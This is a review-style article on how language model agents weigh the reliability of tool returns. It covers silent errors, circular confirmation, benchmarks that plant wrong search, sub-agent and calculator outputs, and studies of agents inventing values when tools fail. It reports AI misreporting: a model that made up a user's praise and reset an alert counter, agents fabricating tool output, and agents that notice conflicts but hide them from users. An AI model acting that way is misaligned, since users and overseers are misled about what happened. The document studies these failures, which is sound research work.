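# How well language model agents judge the reliability of their own tools and inputs

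## What it means to model the reliability of an input

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. People use such agents to search the web, write and repair software, and do multi-step office work. The model has some knowledge from training, but it learns about its current task mostly from text, such as search results, program output, files, logs and notes from earlier sessions. Some of that text is wrong. The agent also rereads text that it wrote or altered earlier but that looks as if it came from an outside source.

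Modelling the reliability of an input means keeping an estimate of how much that input should change the agent's beliefs. General wariness is not enough, because the agent has to distinguish between inputs. For example, a log might contain both a measured temperature and a number the agent typed in as a placeholder. The two look identical in the file, but only the measurement is evidence about the weather.

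### How text reaches an agent

The model in an agent cannot run anything itself. In the setup described in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and an ordinary program around the model carries out the request. The program then sends the model a new input containing the original messages, the model's request and the tool's output. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Claude, Anthropic's model, never receives the code behind a tool that a developer supplies. It gets a description of the tool and, after each call, the text or data that the tool outputs, called a *tool return*, so it has to judge the tool's reliability by what the tool returns.

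Some failures come with a warning. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that if a weather service is down, for instance, the surrounding program can attach an error flag to the result, and the model receives a message that the connection failed. But the program can only flag errors it detects. If the service returns last week's temperature instead, no error is flagged. A wrong result that looks normal and has no error message is a *silent error*.

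*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, adds each tool return to the end of the prompt, so every new prompt begins with the whole of the old one. That history has to fit in the *context window*, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once, and an agent that makes hundreds of calls can fill it. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with something shorter. In an early version, the model wrote a summary, which became the input for later turns. Anthropic also offers developers compaction, along with a setting that deletes old tool returns but keeps the record that each call took place. Its memory feature lets an agent write notes to outside storage, called a *memory store*, and read them in later sessions. These methods save space, but they can leave an agent with a conclusion and no longer the evidence for it.

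Each message in the context carries a *role label*, which the application attaches, not the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, defines the label as the source of the message: "system" for OpenAI, "developer" for whoever built the application, "user" for the person using it, "assistant" for text sampled from the model and "tool" for the output of a program. Bolin describes roles as showing how much weight the content should have, and in the *Model Spec* that weight is authority to give instructions. Assistant and tool messages have no such authority by default, so an agent should not obey a command it finds in a web page. These levels of authority do not help the agent decide whether to believe what the page says about, for example, a museum's opening hours.

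The role label also records only the last step by which a text reached the model. When an agent writes a file and opens it later, the contents come back as a tool return, under the same label as a stranger's file. Text labeled as the assistant's can also come from someone else, since OpenAI lets developers insert assistant messages that the model never produced. Role labels are therefore a limited guide to *provenance*, meaning where a piece of information came from and what happened to it on the way.

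Some models do not distinguish even this limited cue, the role label. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text under the assistant, user or system label and compared the models' internal representations. In 13 of 25 models with public weights, the representation of the assistant-labelled copy was distinct from the other two. Seven of those 13 could also identify their own messages when asked. One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the rest. None of the other 12 models could identify their own messages, and overwriting the internal distinction in models that had this ability removed it. Because the text was identical under every label, the experiment measures sensitivity to the label, not whether a model can recognize its own prose. Within a conversation,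 the label is most of the evidence a model has about which messages are its own, but it cannot show whether the model wrote a file that comes back under the "tool" label.

### What a report is worth

Bayes' rule sets the standard for how far a report should move a belief. It is easiest to use in terms of odds. For a claim $H$ and a report $E$,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

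The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the report is equally likely either way, so it should not change how likely we think the claim is, however confidently it is worded.

Suppose a user asks whether a small museum opens on Mondays. The agent has no *prior knowledge*, meaning nothing from training that would let it answer without tools, so it starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. It finds a listings site that says the museum is open on Mondays. The site is right 90% of the time, whether or not the museum opens on Mondays, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. Then the agent finds a leaflet that says the same thing. The leaflet is also right 90% of the time, and its editor checked the hours separately, so the agent multiplies the odds by 9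 again, to 81 to 1, or about 98.8%.

If the agent finds a travel blog instead of the leaflet, and the blogger copied the listings site, the blog would carry the same line whether or not the museum opens on Mondays. Once the agent has read the site, the blog's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 90%. An agent that counts agreeing pages will get 98.8% with either the leaflet or the blog. If the blogger is equally likely to have copied or checked, the ratio is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or roughly 1.7, and the probability comes out near 94%. An agent can do better than counting without knowing exactly which sources copied which, but it does need some idea of how likely copying is.

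Finally, suppose that the agent never found the listings site. Earlier in the job it drafted a visitor page and typed "open Mondays" to see how the layout looked, and now a search returns that page. The agent would have typed those words whether or not they were true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 50%. If the agent treats the page as another 90% source, its confidence rises to 90% with no new evidence. This error is *circular confirmation*, which means treating something that derives from one's own earlier claim or action as independent support.

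Text that an agent wrote itself can still be useful evidence. If the agent had typed "open Mondays" because it had just read the listings site, the page would preserve that evidence. The page would then be worth a factor of 9 to an agent that had lost the original, but nothing extra to an agent that had already counted it. The page's value as evidence depends on why the agent wrote the words, which a bare note usually leaves out.

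Many questions have more than two possible answers, and Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, write out the general case. Let $r$ be the chance that a source gives the right answer. When it proposes an answer $v$, the likelihood ratio in favour of $v$ over some rival $y$ is

$$\frac{r}{(1-r)\,\nu(v\mid y)}$$

where $\nu(v\mid y)$ is the share of the source's mistakes that land on $v$ when the truth is $y$. With ten possible answers and mistakes spread evenly, a 90% source gives a ratio of 0.9/(0.1/9) = 81 against any single rival. If $v$ is the one mistake this source always makes when the truth is $y$, the ratio falls to 9. Kawada and Kellis use the example of a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, where the correct answer is 127. The last digit is right, so a quick check of that digit will not catch the error. A reasoner who knew that this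 calculator tends to slip in the tens column would take 137 as rather weak grounds for preferring 137 to 127.

A single trust score per tool is too coarse, because the same tool deserves more belief for some answers than for others. Current models also fall short of the standard set by Bayes' rule. In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests, nine models gave the preferences they had formed before seeing the outside answer only 0.20 to 0.65 of the weight that the rule gives them.

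### Observing a fact and bringing it about

The reason the placeholder page has a likelihood ratio of 1 applies well beyond web pages. Someone who sees a barometer fall learns that a storm may be coming, but they learn nothing about the weather if they pushed the needle down themselves, even though the dial shows the same reading. In causal theory, the push is an *intervention*, written do($x$) to distinguish it from an observed $x$.

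The DeepMind report *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains why a model that learns by predicting sequences is liable to lose this distinction. In its smallest example, one closed box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings of the expert, but the recordings leave out what the expert knew.

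As a predictor the model is as good as it could be. When the expert reaches for box 1, the model infers that the prize is in box 1, and it is right every time. Then someone lets the model play. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks box 1 by what amounts to a coin toss. Its own choice is now part of the sequence, and it reads that choice the way it learned to read the expert's:

$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid \text{chose 1})=1 \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad P(\text{prize in 1}\mid \text{do(chose 1)})=\tfrac12$$

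The model now assigns probability 1 to winning a prize, and would have done the same had it picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. The choices in the recordings carried information about the boxes because hidden knowledge drove them. The model chose without any such knowledge, so the correct calculation leaves out how probable its choice was under each arrangement, which is the same as giving that choice a likelihood ratio of 1.

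A longer version of the experiment used five slot-machine arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the recorded expert pulled the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. One imitator treated its own past pulls as evidence, while the other treated them as interventions. Each played three runs of twenty rounds. The first imitator settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs. In one of those runs, it pulled the same bad arm nineteen times and won five times. The imitator that treated its pulls as interventions was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of every run.

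Three runs of each are weak evidence, but the arithmetic shows the problem fairly clearly. If the deluded imitator treats its own pull of an arm as evidence, the pull multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, against any one rival, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Pulling an arm and losing therefore doubles the odds, so the imitator grows more confident in the arm whether it wins or loses. If it didn't count the pull as evidence, a loss would lower its confidence.

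The same problem can arise in text generation. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has to name a research paper's author and, not knowing, guesses "Maxwell". People who write down an author's name have usually looked at the paper, so once "Maxwell" is in the context, the model can treat it as written by someone who knew, and build on it. The paper points out that a larger model or more data of the same kind would not help, because the model is already predicting its training data correctly.

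In an experiment from *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model while it was reasoning about a move on a grid. They added a sentence in the model's own voice saying that it had looked at the grid again and a different move was correct, although it had not looked again. When the model's eventual move still had a probability below 0.7, its preference switched to the suggested move every time. When the probability was already 0.95 or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. The researchers used neutral sentences of similar form as a control and attributed the effect mainly to what the added sentence asserted. I wouldn't read this as a clean test of self-delusion, since naming a move also suggests it, but the result fits the idea that a model can treat a report of an observation as if it were an observation.

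Ortega and colleagues state some limits of the argument. If the surroundings are informative enough, the agent soon finds out what the expert knew and the delusion hardly matters. The agent can also treat the results of its actions as evidence. They write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects." An agent that writes a program, runs it and sees it crash has learned something about the program. An agent that creates a file can be sure that the file exists, but it knows no more than before about whether the contents are true.

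Douglas and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their outcomes removes the delusion. They also find that the delusion shrinks in small models that play simple games. Developers of AI assistants do train models on their own output, so a current agent may well have learned to treat its guesses as guesses. But learning this depends on the agent telling its own actions from its observations. Ortega and colleagues remark that it is best to treat a word the model produced and the same word from outside as two different symbols. The assistant label can separate them within a conversation, but that distinction is lost when the agent writes its words to a file and a tool later returns them.

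### Four abilities that can come apart

An agent that got every version of the museum question right would be doing several things, which later experiments test separately. One is noticing that a return is wrong, which the agent might do by comparing it with prior knowledge, other returns, or a quick calculation of its own. To notice that the calculator's 137 is wrong, the agent has to work out the tens column, but it doesn't need any view about where the number came from.

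Another part of modeling an input's reliability is knowing who produced it. Psychologists have studied the human version for decades as *reality monitoring*, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye's term for telling memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. According to the theory in *Monitoring what is real*, human memories carry no source tag, so people infer the source from the character of the memory. Memories of perceived events tend to have more detail about sensations and setting, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of the thinking that produced them. The inference often fails. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) notes that people who learn word pairs often mistake a word they imagined for one they saw, and applies the word-pair test to language models. For a model, the equivalent ability is *source attribution*,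 saying whether a remembered item came from outside or from the model itself. An agent's messages do have source tags, but when a tag is missing, a sentence in a file offers little sensory detail from which to infer its source.

Knowing whether two sources share an origin is a third ability, and an agent can lack it while being good at the other two. The agent wrote neither the listings site nor the travel blog, so if both are correct, its only possible mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Experiments with copied evidence test for this mistake.

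Modeling the reliability of an input also involves acting on the errors one notices. Kawada and Kellis found a wide gap between noticing and acting when they compared how often a model correctly judged a proposed answer as a checker with how often it adopted the same answer when given it as evidence in a problem to solve. On logic problems with a set of constraints to satisfy, models adopted between 93 and 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected as checkers. An agent's score at spotting errors is therefore very little help in predicting whether it will rely on them.

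The philosopher Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that an agent should not simply drop whatever it judges unreliable. In Agolli's example, an agent correctly finds a security hole in some software. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The evaluator doesn't point to any error, and this time the warning is misleading. The source code is *first-order evidence*, which bears on whether the software has a security hole, while the warning is *higher-order evidence*, which bears on whether the agent reasoned well.

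The best argument for obeying such warnings is statistical. If they are usually right, and the agent cannot tell which ones are wrong, then always obeying them is better than always ignoring them. Agolli accepts this reasoning but doubts that the premise always holds for AI agents. The process that decides which conclusions to keep may use information that is unavailable to the agent's judgment of its own reasoning. A warning system that is reliable overall may also be unreliable in the cases where it conflicts with the agent's conclusion. Agolli proposes that a negative judgment should trigger a further check, a more qualified report or a delay, rather than an automatic veto.

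That seems right for the security hole, where the agent had sound reasons and the warning came with none. It is much less of a defence for the models in the logic problems, which checked the proposed answers, correctly found them invalid, and used them anyway.

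## Tool results that are wrong but look normal

Research on silent errors largely began with *Tools Fail* (2024). Sun, Min and colleagues gave five language models 300 generated arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a calculator output they had altered by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. Accuracy was as much as 47% lower than when the same models had no calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it.

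With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81% when the prompt included a short warning that the tool can be wrong and asked the model to verify the output. Models also did much better when they only had to accept or reject the output. Answering directly and without a warning, GPT-3.5 judged 79% of outputs correctly but solved only 23% of the problems when given the broken calculator's output. Guessing could explain part of that gap, because half of the outputs in the accept-or-reject test were correct and random answers would score 50%. But Sun and colleagues found that models could often reject a wrong number when asked to judge it and still fail to solve the same problem with the calculator, even if they could solve it alone.

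They also tested errors that the tools made on their own. In a simulated household, an object detector might mistake a tomato for an apple, or a planner might send a robot into an obstacle, and two models that were shown the scene had to accept or reject the output. The models' best F1 scores, which fall with both missed errors and false alarms, were between 60 and 69 out of 100.

In all of these tests, the model saw one output and had to do one thing with it. An agent has also chosen the tool and written the call, and it usually has more steps to complete, so it may not think to examine the result.

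### How often agents adopt a planted error

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models three tools and altered what the tools returned.

Agents answered 418 factual questions using web search and chose their own queries. Another model rewrote the real search results to support a wrong answer, which was the same for every agent. There were three versions of the rewritten results. If the question was who the German chancellor is, the first version gave a plausible wrong answer, Olaf Scholz, who is a former chancellor. The second gave Teslan Fengrave, who does not exist. The third gave "11", which is the right answer to a different question in the set.

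The next tool was a *sub-agent*, a second language model that takes on part of a job and reports back. Agents had to summarise papers and novels, and the sub-agent returned only a five-sentence summary of each one, not the text. The researchers either replaced one main claim with a false one or added a false claim. One altered summary described the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, as using convolution instead of attention.

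The last tool was a code executor, used for 300 one-step calculations such as the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5. The agent's code ran correctly, but the surrounding program then multiplied every number in the output by a fixed factor. The milder version at most doubled or halved the numbers, while the harsher version changed them by a factor of between 2 and 101. Half of the outputs in each version also had the wrong sign.

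The *adoption rate* is the share of runs in which the planted content ends up in the agent's final answer, counting only runs where that content reached the agent. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries. Averaged over the 14 models, the adoption rate for plausible errors was 68.0% for search, 40.1% for the sub-agent and 35.5% for the code executor. The override rates were 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5%, respectively.

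| Tool | What the researchers planted | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A plausible wrong answer | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | An invented name or absurd number | 54.7% | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | The answer to an unrelated question | 54.7% | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim in place of a true one | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
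| Sub-agent | An extra false claim | 28.8% | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Numbers off by a factor of up to 2 | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | Numbers off by a factor of 2 to 101 | 85.3% | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Agents seem to filter out some errors, since they adopted fewer of the more absurd ones. They adopted "Teslan Fengrave" almost three times as often as "11", presumably because it looks like a person's name. The sub-agent figures are weaker evidence of suspicion, because an agent writing a short summary can omit the false claim without having doubted it.

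The average for the code executor combines two very different rates. Agents adopted the mild error 56.3% of the time when the output had the right sign, but only 14.7% of the time when the sign was wrong. Models also differed widely. GPT-5.4-nano could do 93.6% of the calculations unaided, yet adopted the wrong output on 60.2% of the ones it could do. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted under 5% of the mild calculation errors but 67.7% of the plausible search errors, so a model that resists one tool's errors may still adopt another's.

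Yang and colleagues then tested four stronger models on the plausible search errors, using 90 of the questions, and none came close to solving the problem. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted between 48.9% and 59.3% of the errors, with override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%. The override rates are rough. Each model tried each question only once without the tool, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%.

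Errors from different tools also add up. In 54 tasks that asked for a literary fact and then a calculation based on it, six models averaged more than 98% accuracy when the tools returned correct results. When the researchers altered both results, accuracy fell to 26.2% if the fact came from a sub-agent and 19.8% if it came from search.

### Errors that come with a message

Agents are much better at handling faults that produce an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks in areas such as travel booking, share trading and file handling, with at most one fault in each run. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth kind, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing.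 A separate model, which was not told which fault, if any, had occurred, then judged from what the agent wrote next whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

The agents treated 91.3% of the announced faults as problems, but only 58.8% of the silent ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs when the call had worked normally, so some of that 58.8% probably comes from agents reporting problems whether or not there was an error. The rates for the three announced faults were within a percentage point of one another, although a timeout calls for a retry and a missing tool calls for a new plan. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error channel and pay less attention to what a result contains.

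*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark of how agents respond to tool faults in 400 tasks that each chain several tools together. The researchers ran nine models on each task without a fault and with four types of fault. A fault was either announced or silent, and affected either the first call to a tool or every call. An agent could recover by retrying, by switching to another tool or, if neither could work, by stopping and explaining why. When only the first call failed, agents recovered from 81.4% of announced faults and about 28% of silent ones. When every call failed, they recovered from 38.1% and about 18%. The gap is smaller for permanent faults mainly because they are hard to get around even with an error message.

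Many of ToolMaze's silent errors were obvious, such as physically impossible values, irrelevant responses and results with required fields missing. The agents' prompt also included a warning that tools may return unexpected data. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when nothing went wrong and about 6% under either type of silent error. The warning raised completion under silent errors to between 25% and 28%.

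Agents would probably do better in ordinary use than these scores suggest. The prompts forbid an agent to replace a tool result with its own knowledge, so an agent might not use the right value even when it knows it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), a later study that reuses the benchmark, found a flaw in the program that runs the agents. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the program ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the conversation, so the model went on as if all the calls had run. This flaw is unrelated to silent faults and could have lowered scores, but it also affects announced faults, so it does not obviously explain the gap between scores on the two kinds of fault.

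Recovery from faults improves more slowly with model size than performance on tasks without faults. Among the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 17.9-point rise in the percentage of tasks completed without faults, but only a 4.9-point rise in recovery from faults. However, six models are few for a trend line, and they come from different developers.

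Two studies differ on whether extra reasoning helps agents handle faulty tool results, probably because they measure different things. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning models treated 9.3 percentage points fewer of the faults as problems, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered no more often. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning lowered the adoption of plausible errors for both of the Qwen models they compared, with every tool. For the larger model, adoption with the search tool fell from 75.7% to 57.7%. Kraishan counts an agent as noticing an error only if it writes something about it, so a model that identifies the error only in its private reasoning is counted as having missed it.

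### Noticing an error and adopting it anyway

Models often fail to report conflicts that they mention in their reasoning. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of six models in runs where the final answer adopted a plausible error. The full reasoning was available for two Qwen models. In such runs with a code executor, the smaller Qwen model mentioned a conflict 87.9% of the time and the larger one 96.0%. They also mentioned the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2% of these runs, respectively, but still answered with the wrong one.

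For search, the two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 49.9% and 59.3% of the adopting runs. The rates for two GPT models were far lower, between 4.1% and 14.6% across both tools, but OpenAI provides only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit such doubts. Mentioning the right value also doesn't show that a model believed it, since the count includes cases where the model considered the value and dismissed it. In the code-executor runs, a "conflict" could be a complaint about rounding or formatting. Even so, the Qwen results are hard to explain as a failure to notice the conflict.

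The agents' behaviour also supports this. Nearly every model made more tool calls when the code executor's output was altered than when it was correct. The extra calls helped less than they might have, because the program applied the same factor to every call on a given problem. An agent that reran its code got the same wrong number, which could easily look like confirmation. It could have exposed the fault by printing the number 1, because the executor would have returned a different number.

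Across search and code execution, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted planted content included any warning to the user about the tool's result. Most of those warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in about half of the search answers where it adopted planted content. Without that model, the rate drops to 1.5%.

The last piece of evidence comes from the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. Yang and colleagues trained probes on three open models, using activations from just after the code executor first returned a result. They included only runs in which the model went on to accept the returned number, whether it was correct or corrupted. The model's final behaviour was therefore the same in both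 groups, and the probe had to tell them apart from the activations.

The probes distinguished corrupted cases from correct ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.993, 0.997 and 1.000 on problems that were not in their training data. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher "corrupted" score to a randomly chosen corrupted case than to a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

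A probe can show that information about whether a number is wrong is available in the model, but not that the model uses it or has anything like a belief that the number is wrong. The probe may also have detected some surface difference between the right and wrong numbers. Still, the probes and the written reasoning together make it unlikely that these models adopted wrong numbers simply because they could not tell them from right ones. Kawada and Kellis found the same gap between noticing an error and acting on it in their logic problems. Yang and colleagues then tried changing the prompts, adding reliability labels, training the models further and changing the activations directly, but these methods were only partly successful at best.

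### The same number from a tool and from a user

If the models could often tell that something was off, why did they go along with it? Yang and colleagues gave six models the same planted content, presented as a tool return, as something the user had found, or as a passage under the heading "Context".

For calculations, models adopted the wrong number far more often when it came from the code executor (40.2%) than when the user supplied it (1.8%) or it appeared under the heading (3.8%). The corresponding override rates were 39.4%, 0.2% and 1.5%. GPT-5.4-mini went from 48.8% when the tool supplied the number to zero when the user did.

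Search and the sub-agent showed no similar gap. Agents adopted search errors 75.4% of the time when the errors came from the tool, 77.4% when they came from the user and 82.7% when they appeared under the heading. For the sub-agent, all three rates were between 36% and 40%. If agents generally trusted anything labeled "tool", search and the sub-agent would have shown a gap as well.

A better explanation is that the models did the calculations themselves when they had no tool, but relied on the code executor when they had one. When the user supplied correct numbers, accuracy was 3.2 percentage points lower than with a working tool, which suggests that the models were working out the answer and not just copying the user's numbers. The prompt for the code executor condition encouraged reliance on the tool by telling the agent to "use the tool to solve the problem". The conditions also differ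 in whether the model has a tool and in how the exchange runs, as Yang and colleagues point out, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the label. It does show that a model's resistance to a wrong number in a prompt is a poor predictor of what it will do with the same number from its own tool.

### When the right answer is one step away

An agent that distrusts a web search result has nowhere better to look, since every search leads to altered pages. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested an easier situation. Their agents analysed small data tables, most with no more than about a dozen rows. A program altered a tool's result before it reached the agent but left the table intact, so the agent could catch the error by checking the rows. For example, an agent that asked which store had the highest revenue might get the answer Store A, with $450,000, when the table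 gives that figure for Store B.

Most of the time, the agents did not check their tool results. On 118 tasks, GPT agents built with three software frameworks succeeded 92% to 99% of the time with correct results and 59% to 67% of the time with altered ones. On 34 numerical tasks in one framework, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 100% with correct results, but with altered ones GPT-5.4-mini scored 32% and Claude 68%. In runs where the model received the altered result, GPT-5.4-mini gave the planted answer without any check or comment 79% of the time, and Claude did so 26% of the time.

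Tao and Yin then tested whether a second attempt helps Claude Haiku 4.5. The model succeeded on 89% of the tasks with one attempt. When it did each task twice and the program kept the second answer, it succeeded on all of them. When the second attempt began with the first answer and an instruction to verify it, the model succeeded on 90%. These scores are weak evidence against verification for two reasons. The program altered only the first relevant result, so the second attempt could get clean data whether or not the model tried to check anything. And on a subset of 20 tasks, human graders raised the verification score from 80% to 100%, so the automatic scoring seems to have missed correct answers.

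Whether the second attempt succeeded depended on the evidence the agent received. In a more controlled experiment, agents reviewed a transcript that already contained altered results. They reached the right answer in 47 of 48 reviews when the new results were unaltered and in none of 48 when they were also altered.

Some agents checked the result and still gave the wrong answer. Tao and Yin counted 101 such cases in 1,572 runs where the program could alter every result, not just the first. In 78 of them, every check also returned altered data. These agents did roughly what a careful person would do, but their checks went through the same faulty channel. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, but the automatic comparison found the correct answer in that data in only one case. This is evidence that a check needs an independent source, and only weak evidence that agents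 ignore corrections they have received.

The kind of check also matters. In one task, the altered result gave a change of −0.145 for a trial's control group, but that figure belonged to the treatment group. Checking whether −0.145 was a reasonable number would not have revealed the mistake. The agent that got it right went back to the rows and checked which group the number came from.

### Whether deferring to a tool is a mistake

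Tools are usually right, so an agent that defers to them will usually be right too. Yang and colleagues measured 94.2% accuracy with unaltered search results and 99.8% with a working code executor. Without tools, the averages were 54.7% and 85.3%, although over a larger set of models. An agent that is right 85.3% of the time without the executor would do better by always accepting its output than by always trusting its own arithmetic, as long as the executor was wrong less than about 15% of the time. The agents had no way to know that the executor in their experiment was wrong every time.

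A high adoption rate therefore does not show that an agent has done anything unreasonable. The override rate is meant to deal with this by leaving out the questions that the model cannot answer alone, and it does rule out plain ignorance as the whole explanation. But the agent does not know which questions it would get right, and even justified confidence may not be enough. Suppose that an agent is right 95% of the time on questions of some kind, that its tool is right 99% of the time, and that their errors are independent. They disagree, and one of them is right. The odds in favour of the tool are

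$$\frac{0.99\times 0.05}{0.95\times 0.01}\approx 5.2$$

or about 84%. The agent should go with the tool, and on the rare occasions when the tool is wrong, this sensible policy will show up as an override.

Guesses can also inflate the override rate. In one extension of the study, agents answered four-choice questions about long texts that only a sub-agent had read, and the override rate was 91.9%. The models averaged 40.3% accuracy without the sub-agent's report and 99.2% with a correct one, so following the report was the best strategy. Someone picking at random would get at least two of three tries right on about 16% of such questions, so many of the correct answers that the agents gave up may have been lucky guesses.

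So the override rate is only part of the answer to the objection, and more of it comes from how deference varies between questions. Even if a search engine has a good record, an agent that weighs its sources should trust it over memory much less for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. But in Yang and colleagues' data, the override rate was 53.9% for facts that never change and 56.1% for fast-changing facts. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several of them switched to Albert II, a monkey that had flown to space earlier but not into orbit.

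The calculation results reflect better on the agents. Override rates were 13.0% for addition and 57.7% for logarithms, as one would expect if a model relies on a tool more when its own arithmetic is less reliable. But agents should reject some errors however reliable the tool has been, such as a search result that gives "11" as the chancellor of Germany. They adopted unrelated answers like this in about one run in eight. The rate was only 6.6% on questions they could answer without the tool, so knowing the right answer gave some protection.

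The agents' silence about conflicts is the hardest thing to excuse. An agent that notices a conflict and sides with the tool may well have made the better choice, but the user would still want to know about it. Mentioning the conflict takes one sentence, yet excluding one model, the agents did so in only 1.5% of the answers that needed it.

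## What agents report when a tool returns nothing usable

A tool can also fail by returning no usable value. Suppose an agent at a bank looks up an account balance, and the account service returns a status of "ok" with unreadable characters where the balance should be. The agent still has to write something, and if it writes that the balance is $4,182.30, it has invented that number.

That sentence then becomes part of the input to every later step. While the broken tool return is still in the context, the agent can compare the two and see that the number has no source. After compaction, or once the agent has copied the number into a file, only the number may remain. It is worthless as evidence, like the "open Mondays" placeholder, but an exact balance looks like the result of a real lookup.

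Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a similar incident from the company's internal use. Someone had asked Fable 5.1 to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. The model claimed that a user, whose name it made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Anyone who then read the counter would have concluded that a person had responded. No tool call had failed. Anthropic found erratic behaviour of this kind in fewer than 0.001% of the completions it monitored.

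An independent web page, *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), collects bug reports that the model described output no tool had produced while running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one report, the model invented both tool output and a user instruction after a batch of parallel calls came back partly cancelled or seemingly empty. These are individual complaints, so they are weak evidence and don't show how common the problem is.

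Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often models invent results. Both end once the model answers, so they don't show what happens when an agent builds on an invented result.

### Broken results with a status of "ok"

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 test items that no model could honestly answer with a value. The items cover 16 fictional internal systems, such as banking, inventory, flights and medical results. Each asks for an exact value that only one tool can supply, such as a patient's latest haemoglobin reading. The surrounding program forced the model to call the tool, then returned the same unusable result however often the model retried. Of the eight types of failure, two (a server error and a timeout) came with an error status and the other six with a status of "ok".

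A larger model sorted the answers into four groups:

- An *honest report* withholds the value and blames the failed tool result.
- A *hedged* answer gives a value and warns that it may be unreliable.
- A *fabrication* gives a value without a warning.
- An *unfaithful refusal* withholds the value but gives a false reason, such as not being allowed to see account balances when the tool exists to look them up.

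Sethi and colleagues call an answer dishonest if it is a fabrication or an unfaithful refusal. The term describes the content of the answer and doesn't require an intention to deceive.

The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 items. They exclude the other 336, which asked for something the tool did not claim to provide, so a refusal could have been truthful. The model answered dishonestly 14.10% of the time when a prompt written in the style of a deployed product told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned, and 10.17% of the time without that instruction.

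| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest, deployment-style prompt | Dishonest, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | ok | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable data | ok | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| A response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% | 5.8% |
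| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% | 1.2% |

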